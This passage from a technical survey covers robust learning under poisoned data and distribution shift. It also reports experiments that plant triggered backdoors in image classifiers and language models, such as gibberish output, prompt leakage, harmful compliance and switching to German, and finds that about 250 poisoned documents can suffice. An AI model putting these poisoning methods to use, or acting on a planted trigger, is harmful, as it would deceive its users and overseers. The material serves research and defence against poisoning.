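Some error is unavoidable under either model. Suppose two rules differ only on one image, which makes up 2% of the data, and the poison rate η is 1%. A nasty adversary changes the label on half of the image's copies, so the learner sees both labels equally often, whichever rule is true. A classifier that gives a fixed answer for each input has to choose one label, and if it chooses the wrong one, it is wrong on 2% of inputs, twice the poison rate. A classifier that picks between the two labels at random, with equal probability,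 is wrong on 1% of inputs on average.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, determined how much such randomised answers can help in general.

| Corruption | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, randomised answers | Both at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 20% and 15% |
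| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

These are worst-case figures. For each one, no learner can do better on some learning problem, and some learner comes within ε of the figure on every problem, given enough data. Blanc shows that fixed answers can do about as well as randomised ones unless some inputs recur often, like the image above.

The figures are also averages over the clean distribution, so a backdoor barely affects them if its trigger almost never occurs in that distribution. A guarantee against nasty noise therefore does not protect against a later shift that makes the trigger common.

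### How a known input distribution reveals corruption

The result in the last row of the table depends on knowing what clean inputs look like. For each candidate rule c, Blanc's learner estimates how many examples an adversary must have changed if c is the true rule.

Suppose dots appear on 0.1% of inputs under the known distribution but on 2% of the training set. The shape rule contradicts the labels of 2.5% of the training examples: 1.5% with a dot and 1% without. If the shape rule is true, the adversary must have changed at least 2.5% of the examples to produce these labels, and at least 1.9% to produce the extra dots. Counting every example that has a dot or contradicts the rule gives a higher minimum. Such examples make up 3% of the training set but only about 0.1% of a clean sample. Each change adds at most one of them, so the adversary must have changed at least about 2.9% of the training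 set.

For each candidate rule, the learner takes the largest such estimate over a limited set of detection functions, including ones like "has a dot". The set has to be limited because, with enough functions, chance patterns in a clean sample would look like corruption. The learner then searches for a classifier that disagrees with each candidate rule no more often than that rule's estimate allows. The estimate for the true rule is at most about η, so the classifier's error is at most η + ε.

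The developer can use a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs instead of a formula for the input distribution, but the sample has to be somewhat larger than the labelled training set. This lowers the achievable error from 1.5η to η, though finding an efficient learner that achieves this remains an open problem.

### Learners that may refuse to answer

The domain adaptation bound is hard to use because computing the discrepancy means searching the whole class of rules. The known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single flat boundary. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this computation by letting the learner refuse. It receives labelled training data and unlabelled target data, and either rejects the target or accepts it and outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must meet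 two conditions:

- If it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε. When no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that always refuses. The target can otherwise be anything, and a learner may accept a large shift that does no harm.

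Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input coordinates. If any moment of the target inputs is too far from its value in training, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so matching moments keep its average nearly the same in both distributions. The true rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof needs one polynomial that is never above it and another that is never below it, with a small average squared gap between them. A class has a low sandwiching degree if all its rules have such pairs of low degree, as is the case for halfspaces and small decision trees.

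Some problems remain hard even when the learner can refuse. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner of the kind they study needs time exponential in d, while ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time.

A learner can also abstain on single inputs. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) certify a prediction as correct when every rule that fits the training data agrees on it. In the bird example with clean data, both rules fit, so the learner abstains on dotted waterbirds. The certificate assumes that the true rule is in the class and fits all the training labels. One dotted waterbird labelled "landbird" breaks this assumption. Only the dot rule still fits, so the learner would certify that rule's wrong answers.

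### Why an exact test is brittle

A few extreme inputs can change a moment drastically. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable averages 3, but if one value in a thousand is replaced by 10, the average rises to about 13 and a strict moment test rejects the target. Yet changing 0.1% of the inputs can change a classifier's error by at most 0.1 percentage points. Anyone able to submit a few odd inputs could therefore make the test reject a target over a harmless change.

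*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces the exact test with a tolerant one, which must accept every target within a chosen total variation distance θ of the training inputs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The tolerant test lets moments differ as long as, for every polynomial p of degree up to k, the average of p² is not many times larger in the target than in training. If this condition fails, the learner removes outliers until it holds.

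The filter compares the target inputs with a clean reference sample of training inputs. A parameter α between 0 and 1 controls how conservative the filter is.

1. Use the reference sample to estimate the average of p² for every polynomial p of degree up to k.
2. Discard target inputs on which some polynomial with a reference average of at most 1 takes an enormous value.
3. Among the polynomials whose reference average is at most 1, find the one with the largest average of p² over the remaining target inputs.
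4. If this largest average is at most about 50/α, stop.
5. Otherwise find the lowest threshold τ for which the share of target inputs with p² above τ is at least 10/α times the share in the reference sample. Remove those inputs and return to step 3.

Step 5 always has a threshold to use. If the target share were below 10/α times the reference share at every τ, the target average of p² would be below 10/α, and the filter would already have stopped. The threshold also protects ordinary inputs, because each region it removes holds at least ten times as many target inputs as expected from the reference sample.

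In an example with k = 1 and α = 1, there are a million target inputs with 30 coordinates each. All coordinates are standard Gaussian, except that in 1,000 of the inputs the first coordinate is 300 or −300, equally often. The average square of the first coordinate is then about 91 instead of 1, which exceeds the stopping value of 50. If sampling error is ignored, the filter removes inputs whose first coordinate is more than about 3.9 from zero, which include all 1,000 outliers and about 111 ordinary inputs. If the outliers were at 10 or −10 instead, the average square would be only 1.1 and the filter would leave them in.

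### One filter for shift and for poison

For a shift, Goel and colleagues apply the filter to the target inputs with α = 1. The learner refuses if the filter removes more than about 2θ of them. With θ = 1%, a tolerable shift can supply at most 1% unusual inputs, and the filter removes at most about another 1% of ordinary ones, so a learner that sees more than 2% removed can safely refuse. If it accepts, it fits a polynomial to the training data, and the target error is at most

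O(λ) + 2θ + ε,

where O(λ) means a constant times λ. The theorem assumes that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a standard Gaussian or uniformly random strings of +1 and −1, and that the class has a low sandwiching degree.

The same filter can instead decide input by input when to abstain, but this weakens the guarantee. If the learner may refuse a share r of ordinary inputs, its error is of order λ/r, where λ is the joint error. Setting r to about √λ makes the error and refusal rates both of order √λ, which is the best possible. For example, a joint error of 1% could mean error and refusal rates of about 10% each.

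For nasty noise, Goel and colleagues apply the filter to the training set, then fit a polynomial to the remaining examples. The error on clean data is at most 4η + ε, twice the optimum for a deterministic classifier.

Neither theorem covers poisoned training inputs and a shifted target together. The shift theorem allows wrong labels, and relabelling a share η of the training examples raises λ by at most η. But planted inputs break its assumption about the training distribution, and they can make the filter useless. In the earlier two-number example, the planted pattern adds 1 to a coordinate whose ordinary variance is 0.0001. If the pattern appears on 30% of inputs in use, the average square of that coordinate is about 3,000 times its value in a clean reference sample. If the developer instead uses the poisoned training set as the reference, the ratio is 273 when the pattern is on 0.1% of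 training examples, and 30 when it is on 1%. A ratio of 30 is below the stopping value of 50, so a filter of degree one removes nothing. The learner would then accept the shift, although the classifier is close to guessing on negative examples with the pattern.

### When most of the data are contaminated

In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) refine the filter so that it controls the averages of polynomials as well as the averages of their squares. Under nasty noise, this lowers the guaranteed error from 4η + ε to 2η + ε. The guarantee also covers more classes, because low-degree polynomials now only need to approximate the true rule on average and no longer have to bound it from above and below.

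They also study heavy contamination, where the adversary may add more examples than the clean set contains but may not remove any. If the full training set is at most Q times as large as its clean part, the error on the clean distribution is at most

Q × opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the whole contaminated set. Suppose 10,000 examples are clean and the adversary adds 20,000, so Q = 3. If the best rule gets 600 of the 30,000 examples wrong, opt is 2% and the bound is 6% + ε. If the added inputs are strange but the true rule fits all their labels, opt is zero and the bound is just ε. Contamination of this second kind need not be malicious. Correctly labelled X-rays pooled from other hospitals would also count, as long as one rule in the class fits every hospital.

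Wrong labels weaken the guarantee much more. If the best rule gets 5,000 of the 30,000 examples wrong, the bound is 50%, which guarantees nothing useful. This is mostly unavoidable, since Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee less than half of Q × opt, even when some rule fits the clean data perfectly. Their heavy-contamination result again requires a low sandwiching degree. It also requires a clean reference sample from a hypercontractive distribution (one, such as a Gaussian, under which a polynomial rarely takes values far above its average size).

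### How far the results reach towards deep networks

The algorithms are efficient only in theory. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so a polynomial of degree two already has more than 11 billion terms. The required degree also grows quickly as ε shrinks. For learning an intersection of several halfspaces under nasty noise, the running time in the 2025 paper is d raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, and 1/ε⁸ is 100 million when ε = 0.1.

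Photographs and text do not follow Gaussian distributions either, and the theorems do not show that the rules a deep network can learn have a low sandwiching degree. The flexibility of deep networks also makes the domain adaptation bound less useful. If F contains every possible rule, some rule agrees with h on all the source inputs and contradicts it everywhere else. Since new photographs are almost never exact copies of old ones, the discrepancy is then close to 100% even for a harmless shift. A smaller class makes the discrepancy more informative but makes a small λ less likely.

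The assumption of a known input distribution is therefore the hardest to carry over, but the guarantees depend heavily on it. It supplies the kind of extra information that a detector needs, because backdoors are otherwise indistinguishable from natural features. In practice, it means keeping a set of inputs, labelled or not, that an attacker could not have touched. Developers who train on web data may not have one.

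Goel and colleagues warn that abstaining from prediction can be unfair if the rejected inputs overlap heavily with minority groups. A filter measures only how unusual an input is compared with the reference sample, so a hospital whose patients are rare in that sample may get refusals even when the model would have predicted correctly.

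## Experiments on classifiers: planting and strengthening spurious features

The guarantees above do not apply to deep networks, so researchers have to train networks on poisoned data to find out how it affects them. In the simplest experiments, they plant a known pattern in the training set.

### How few examples a network needs

In 2022, Yang and colleagues did this with three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothing) and CIFAR10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each and the third has 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added one fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images. The labels stayed correct, so the method was the same as clean-label poisoning, but the researchers were more interested in patterns that enter a dataset by accident.

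They tried seven patterns. Three were small marks in one part of the image. Three were noise over the whole image, at three strengths, which they generated once and kept fixed. The last, used only on MNIST, resembled the digit one, to see whether a network would link a core feature of one class to another class.

To measure what a network had learned, they defined a spurious score. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network gives to the target class c for image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern added. With K classes, the spurious score is the share of test images for which

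f_c(x′) − f_c(x) > 1/K.

All three datasets have ten classes, so the threshold is 0.1. If the pattern raises the probability of "zero" for a picture of a seven from 1% to 15%, the picture counts, even though the network may still answer "seven". The score can therefore reveal an association before the association changes any answers.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three patterned examples than with none, for all three datasets and both target classes tried in each. Three examples in 60,000 is a poison rate of 0.005%. The digit-like pattern also raised the score, and the CIFAR10 networks learned patterns even though their training shifted the images at random. Noise generally scored higher than the small marks, so Yang and colleagues suggest that spread-out patterns may be easier to learn. But a pattern that covers the whole image can also change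 it more in total, so the higher scores could come from the size of the change rather than its spread.

This had almost no visible effect on clean accuracy, which stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR10 across all the networks. The researchers then simulated a distribution shift by adding the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Accuracy on these images dropped even for networks trained without the pattern, because strong noise makes any picture harder to recognise. It began to drop further when the training set contained around 10 to 100 patterned examples, or about 0.02% to 0.2% of the set. One to three examples were enough to create a measurable association, but more were needed to cause many extra errors.

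Natural features can have the same effect. Each photograph in NICO++, another dataset, has one label for the object and one for the context, such as autumn, grass or water. In each trial, Yang and colleagues removed every training photograph with a given context, then put back a few from a single class. If only aeroplanes appear in autumn scenes during training, a network might mistake a bear in an autumn wood for an aeroplane. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted how often it made this kind of error. Putting back ten photographs had a statistically significant effect in five of nine trials. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in nine on average, but the other four trials show that a network does not always pick up a context from ten examples.

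In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses from a network's outputs whether it trained on a particular image. When patterned images were rare, these guesses were also generally more accurate for them than for other images, which suggests that the network had partly memorised the patterned ones.

The linear theory suggested weight decay and input noise as remedies, and both helped. On Fashion, a well-chosen amount of either one lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on patterned images with little loss of clean accuracy. Noise worked better here than in the linear model, where it also lowered accuracy on patterned inputs. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, reduced the association only when it also reduced clean accuracy. None of the three removed the association completely. A developer who doesn't know the pattern can't measure the spurious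 score, so they have no direct way to choose the right amount of noise or decay.

### One token in a fine-tuned language model

More recent experiments plant words in the text used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer of the model, so a higher rank gives it more capacity.

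In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 22 million to 24 billion parameters to classify text. They added dates, country names or HTML tags to the training texts of one class. In the most extreme test, every training text of that class contained one date, and they then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 98.7% of the test texts to class 0 when the dates had been planted in class 0, and 98.0% to class 1 when they had been planted in class 1. A model trained without planted dates assigned 56% to class 0.

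*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends this work, explains that the dates differed from text to text. The models had therefore learned to respond to dates in general, and a filter that looked for one repeated string would have missed the dates. The poison rates in these experiments are thousands of times higher than the lowest rates in the image experiments, so the results show how completely a model can come to rely on a token, but not how rare the token can be.

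The effect of adapter rank depended on the amount of corruption. The researchers measured the gap between accuracy on a clean test set and accuracy on one where the tokens accompany the same class as in training. Under light corruption, with one token per affected text, the gap for the smallest model widened as rank increased. The gap usually narrowed as rank increased under heavy corruption, where half of the affected class's texts received added tokens equal to 10% of the text's length.

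| Model under heavy corruption | Task | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 16 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs, 22 million parameters | Film reviews | 20.1 points | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | Film reviews | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Film reviews | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Arctic-embed-xs, 22 million | Common-sense questions | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | Common-sense questions | 4.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

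Mateos Salles suggests that this pattern arises because a planted token shifts the model's internal representation of a text in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can use, while the meaning of a text takes several directions to capture. Under heavy corruption, the token alone no longer explains enough of the training data, so the adapter uses extra rank to learn meaning. Under light corruption, learning more about meaning barely reduces the training loss, so the adapter keeps relying on the token. The thesis does not present this as a proof, and the pattern has exceptions. In the last two rows of the table, a higher rank did not help, and under light corruption a 335-million-parameter model relied slightly less on dates as rank increased.

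The measure may explain part of the reversal. The gap cannot be larger than the model's error rate on clean data, because a model that is already right 96% of the time can gain at most four points from a token. If a higher rank improves clean accuracy, the gap can shrink even though the model relies on the token as much as before. This limit may also explain Llama's small gaps and the effect of longer training, which cut the smallest model's gap at rank 1 from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. Size alone does not prevent the effect, since the 24-billion-parameter model had a gap of 12.3 points.

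People also share adapters. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them, and users often merge one into a model after only a quick check. The paper's experiments show that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, so a user can acquire a planted feature without handling the poisoned data.

### Why CLIP resisted

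Experiments on images gave a different result. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its contrastive training loss pulls the representations of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Mateos Salles fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR10 after adding patches to the training images of some classes.

The image encoder alone, trained as an ordinary classifier, was vulnerable only when every training image of a class had a patch. With a different patch for each of the ten classes and patches on 75% of the training images, the accuracy gap between patched and clean test images was at most 4 points for LoRA adapters. The unpatched quarter was apparently enough for the network to keep recognising the objects. When every training image had a patch, the gap rose to between 77 and 89 points. It was about 10 points when every image of just one class had a patch,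 and about 50 with five such classes. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so these gaps are what one would expect if the network failed on nearly every clean image of the patched classes.

The full model, with captions and the contrastive loss, showed almost no effect. The gap was mostly below 0.1 points, even when every training image of the affected class had the patch or when the patch was as large as the image. Mateos Salles argues that the caption acts as an anchor because it contains no trace of the patch, so training penalises any change that moves an image away from its caption.

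This is probably not the whole explanation, because using a patch that only horses have would also bring pictures of horses closer to the caption for horses. Another possible explanation is that CLIP already matches CIFAR10 images to their captions well, leaving little error for a patch to reduce. The result covers one version of CLIP and one dataset, and the thesis recommends testing others.

### Why paraphrasing is not a cure

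If planted words look out of place, a language model might remove them by rewriting the training texts. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the success of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing may have removed nearly the whole effect for the kinds of token in that test, although they treat the remaining 18.8% as evidence that some of the attack survives. The 50.1% looks like the share of all answers that were wrong, because an attack that always forces the same answer makes half of the answers wrong in a balanced task with two classes. The 18.8% may therefore be mostly ordinary error, since DistilBERT, the classifier in the thesis's version of this test, gets 20.3% of film reviews wrong even when it trains on untouched text.

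Names and numbers were harder to remove. In one example, the word "Argentina" at the end of a review of a biographical film led the paraphrasing model to describe a film about Argentina. One paraphrasing model kept "Shakespeare" in 82% of film reviews, while another kept HTML tags in only 3%. The researchers chose eight combinations of model, dataset and words in which more than 75% of the tokens survived. After fine-tuning on the paraphrased texts, adding the opposite class's token to a test text changed 62% to 85% of predictions. Because the combinations were chosen for their high survival rates, these figures show what a careful attacker could achieve, not the effect of a typical word.

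Grammar-correction software did worse, keeping 70% to 95% of the planted names and numbers. This is what one would expect, since a name in an odd place is not necessarily a grammatical error.

### Poison made of useful features

An attacker can also attach useful features to the wrong class, whereas the patterns so far have nothing to do with any class. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) did this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a trained network to misclassify them. They changed the training images in this way, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks from scratch. No colour value changed by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

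| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.6% | 66.6% |
| Random noise | 90.5% | not reported |
| Adversarial changes towards any wrong class | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial changes towards a chosen wrong class | 7.3% | 1.5% |

The poisoned networks did worse than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. They failed even on the original versions of their own training images. The random noise did little harm, so the size of the changes did not cause the low accuracy.

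Suppose the poisoner alters pictures of hens so that a trained network classifies them as ostriches. The pictures still look like hens to people and keep the label "hen". A new network trained on them learns to associate the faint ostrich features with that label. It then classifies clean pictures of ostriches as hens, because they contain the same features. Ordinary images therefore affect this network much as adversarial examples affect a normal one. This is a distribution shift in which the relationship between the faint features and the label reverses between training and use.

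Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabeling each altered image with the wrong class that the original network assigned to it, so a hen with ostrich features was labeled "ostrich". Networks trained on these pairs did almost as well on clean images as networks trained on clean data, so the faint features must carry real information about the other class. A defender could not use this relabeling as a remedy, because it requires the network that the poisoner used to alter the images.

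The attack mainly makes data useless, and it does its full damage only when nearly all of the training data is poisoned. When only part of the data was poisoned, networks did about as well as if they had been trained on the clean part alone. The researchers therefore present the attack as a protection against scraping, which a social media company could apply to its users' photographs before publishing them. In a face recognition test, altering only the photographs of the people to be protected cut accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%.

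### Poisoning one group

Subpopulation poisoning, the attack on a whole group of inputs, needs no added pattern in either training or use. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the group with a function F, which is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. They measure two quantities:

target damage = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 1

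collateral damage = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 0

A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. In its basic form, the attacker adds examples that resemble the target group with a wrong label. The attacker needs data similar to the training set, but does not need to see the training set itself or the model's weights.

In one of the strongest cases, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the 25,000-image training set, caused an error rate of 74% on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to that of a clean model. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, adding one poisoned record for each clean record in a subpopulation raised the error by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit subpopulation, but by an average of 15 points across the ten worst-hit.

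The easiest groups to attack are those that are distinct in the network's representations. Jagielski and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters, first by their raw pixels and then by their representations inside a network. For the five most vulnerable clusters, average target damage rose from 19 points with raw pixels to 33 with the deepest layer tested. They also proved that learners that classify each input by its neighbours, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, are inherently vulnerable, because if most of the examples in a group have the wrong label, no other part of the training data counteracts it.

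As with a planted pattern, the failure can go unnoticed while the group is rare, but it can sharply raise the overall error if a later shift makes the group common.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models are easier to poison in this way. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on the Adult records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. Their attacker changed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. The table shows average target damage for the comments when the attacker changed two-thirds of the labels in a group. BERT Tiny is the smallest of the three language models and DistilBERT the largest.

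| Comments in the group | BERT Tiny | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 1 point | 13 points | 8 points |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27 | 61 | 58 |
| More than 5,000 | 84 | 83 | 83 |

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as relating to Buddhism, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy and BERT Medium lost 82. The smaller model probably lost less because it lacked the capacity to treat this group differently from other comments. In every model, very small groups were hard to poison and the largest groups were easy to poison.

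When two-thirds of a group's labels are wrong, a model that learns the group well should learn the wrong answer. The vulnerability of larger models is therefore partly a side effect of their ability to learn about uncommon groups from few examples, which developers want. Larger models were not always more vulnerable, though. DistilBERT was affected slightly less than BERT Medium in the smaller groups, and on the photographs the models differed little. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily. All the models in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards, so the results do not establish what happens in today's large language models.

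### When adversarial training strengthens a spurious feature

A developer can strengthen a spurious feature without any poison. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues traced the conflict between adversarial training and changed backgrounds to the way the attacker's changes are limited. In their linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ. If σ² is the ordinary average squared error and ε is the limit on the attacker's changes, the loss that adversarial training minimises is

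0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

with the two constants rounded. The last term penalises large weights, and the limit on the attacker determines how ‖θ‖ measures their size. Under an ℓ2 limit, which applies to the overall size of the change, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which applies to each feature separately, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

As an original example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 0.5 on each, and its predictions on the training data will be the same. Under the ℓ2 limit, the size of the weights is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so adversarial training favors the model that uses both features. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the size is 1 in both cases, so adversarial training favors neither model. But if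 the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 on it has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The size under the ℓ∞ limit then falls to 0.67, and adversarial training again favors the model that uses both features.

Tests on twenty adversarially trained image classifiers are broadly consistent with this analysis. Waterbirds shows birds in front of either their usual backgrounds or the wrong ones. The accuracy gap between the two was larger than a normally trained network's in all ten classifiers trained with the ℓ2 limit and in six of the ten trained with the ℓ∞ limit. On ImageNet-9, which swaps the backgrounds of everyday objects, the counts were nine and five. Random backgrounds cut the accuracy of one adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its normally trained counterpart.

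Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so the researchers checked whether it had simply made the classifiers worse in general. They divided each classifier's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on the original test set. The ratio was about the same for all the classifiers on blur, noise and similar corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact. It was lower for the adversarially trained classifiers on household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The extra loss appeared only when the shift broke the correlations the classifiers had learned.

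Other changes to the training inputs can have the opposite effect. The random noise in Yang and colleagues' experiments reduced reliance on rare patterns, probably because it hid faint patterns without targeting the features the network used most. Training on altered inputs can therefore make a model more or less dependent on spurious features, depending on how the alterations are chosen and how strong the spurious feature is.

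A spurious feature can even make a model more robust to adversarial attacks, as long as the data do not shift. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR10 images so that most pictures from five of the classes were slightly red and most from the other five were slightly green. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test images were tinted in the same way. Networks that relied on the tint would therefore score higher on a test of adversarial robustness that used such data.

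## Experiments on language models: how much poison is needed and how long it lasts

A language model's training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to behave like an assistant. Outsiders can tamper with web text much more easily than with post-training examples, so several of the largest experiments put the poison in the pretraining data. These experiments test whether an attacker needs more poison as training sets grow, and whether the poison still has an effect after post-training.

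### The first poisoned pretraining runs

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to track the effects of poisoning through both pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained OLMo models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger in the input was supposed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and trained the model to favor one product over another or to make a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

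Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models answered as fluently as clean ones. The harmful-compliance backdoor did not persist, although the trigger still made the models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

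They then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack, which still persisted at 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. But all their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. If the attack needs a share of 0.001%, an attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens in a training set of 10 trillion, but if it needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives no protection.

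### 250 documents in models of different sizes

To separate the two explanations, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in total.

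The attack was a version of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably worse.

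The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, and by the end of training the increase in perplexity was above 200. It failed with 100. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model the poison rate was therefore

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
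|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poison rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last without weakening the attack. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

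Larger models learn more from each example, so in the main runs this advantage could have cancelled out the dilution by clean text. In the extra runs, which used half and double the data at the same model size, the attack still worked about equally well.

Souly and colleagues tested only three counts, including 250, so their experiment shows that the threshold for this attack is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and the threshold is different for other behaviours.

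### Switching languages, and poisoning during fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5% of training examples, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The amount of clean data it had trained on beforehand made little difference. Checkpoints from early, midway and late in training all learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate.

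The attack did need more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. A model updates its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. In these runs a batch held 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples would be used up in two updates if they made up half of each batch, but would last for ten if they made up a tenth. In a realistic attack, poison would be so rare that a batch would seldom contain more than one poisoned document, so this effect would hardly matter.

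In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Its language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate had a larger effect than dataset size. In one test, the number needed varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate.

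A "near-constant" number can still grow slowly. In the formulas the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. According to the formulas for the two models, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by only 11% to 17%. Other formulas could fit the same data about as well, so these are unreliable for much larger datasets.

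In the Llama runs, the dataset paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was followed by a refusal. Only the amount of unrelated, harmless data varied independently of the amount of poison. The runs therefore show that unrelated clean data do not weaken the backdoor, but they provide less evidence about clean examples that resemble the poison.

### Post-training as a distribution shift

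Post-training changes the distribution a model learns from, since web pages give way to conversations and the poison disappears from the data. The two-number example in the theory section gives one reason why a backdoor might survive this change. Suppose training continues on clean data, where the second number contains only noise of variance v = 0.0001. With small gradient steps, the two weights change as

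da/dt = −2(a − 0.5)

db/dt = −vb.

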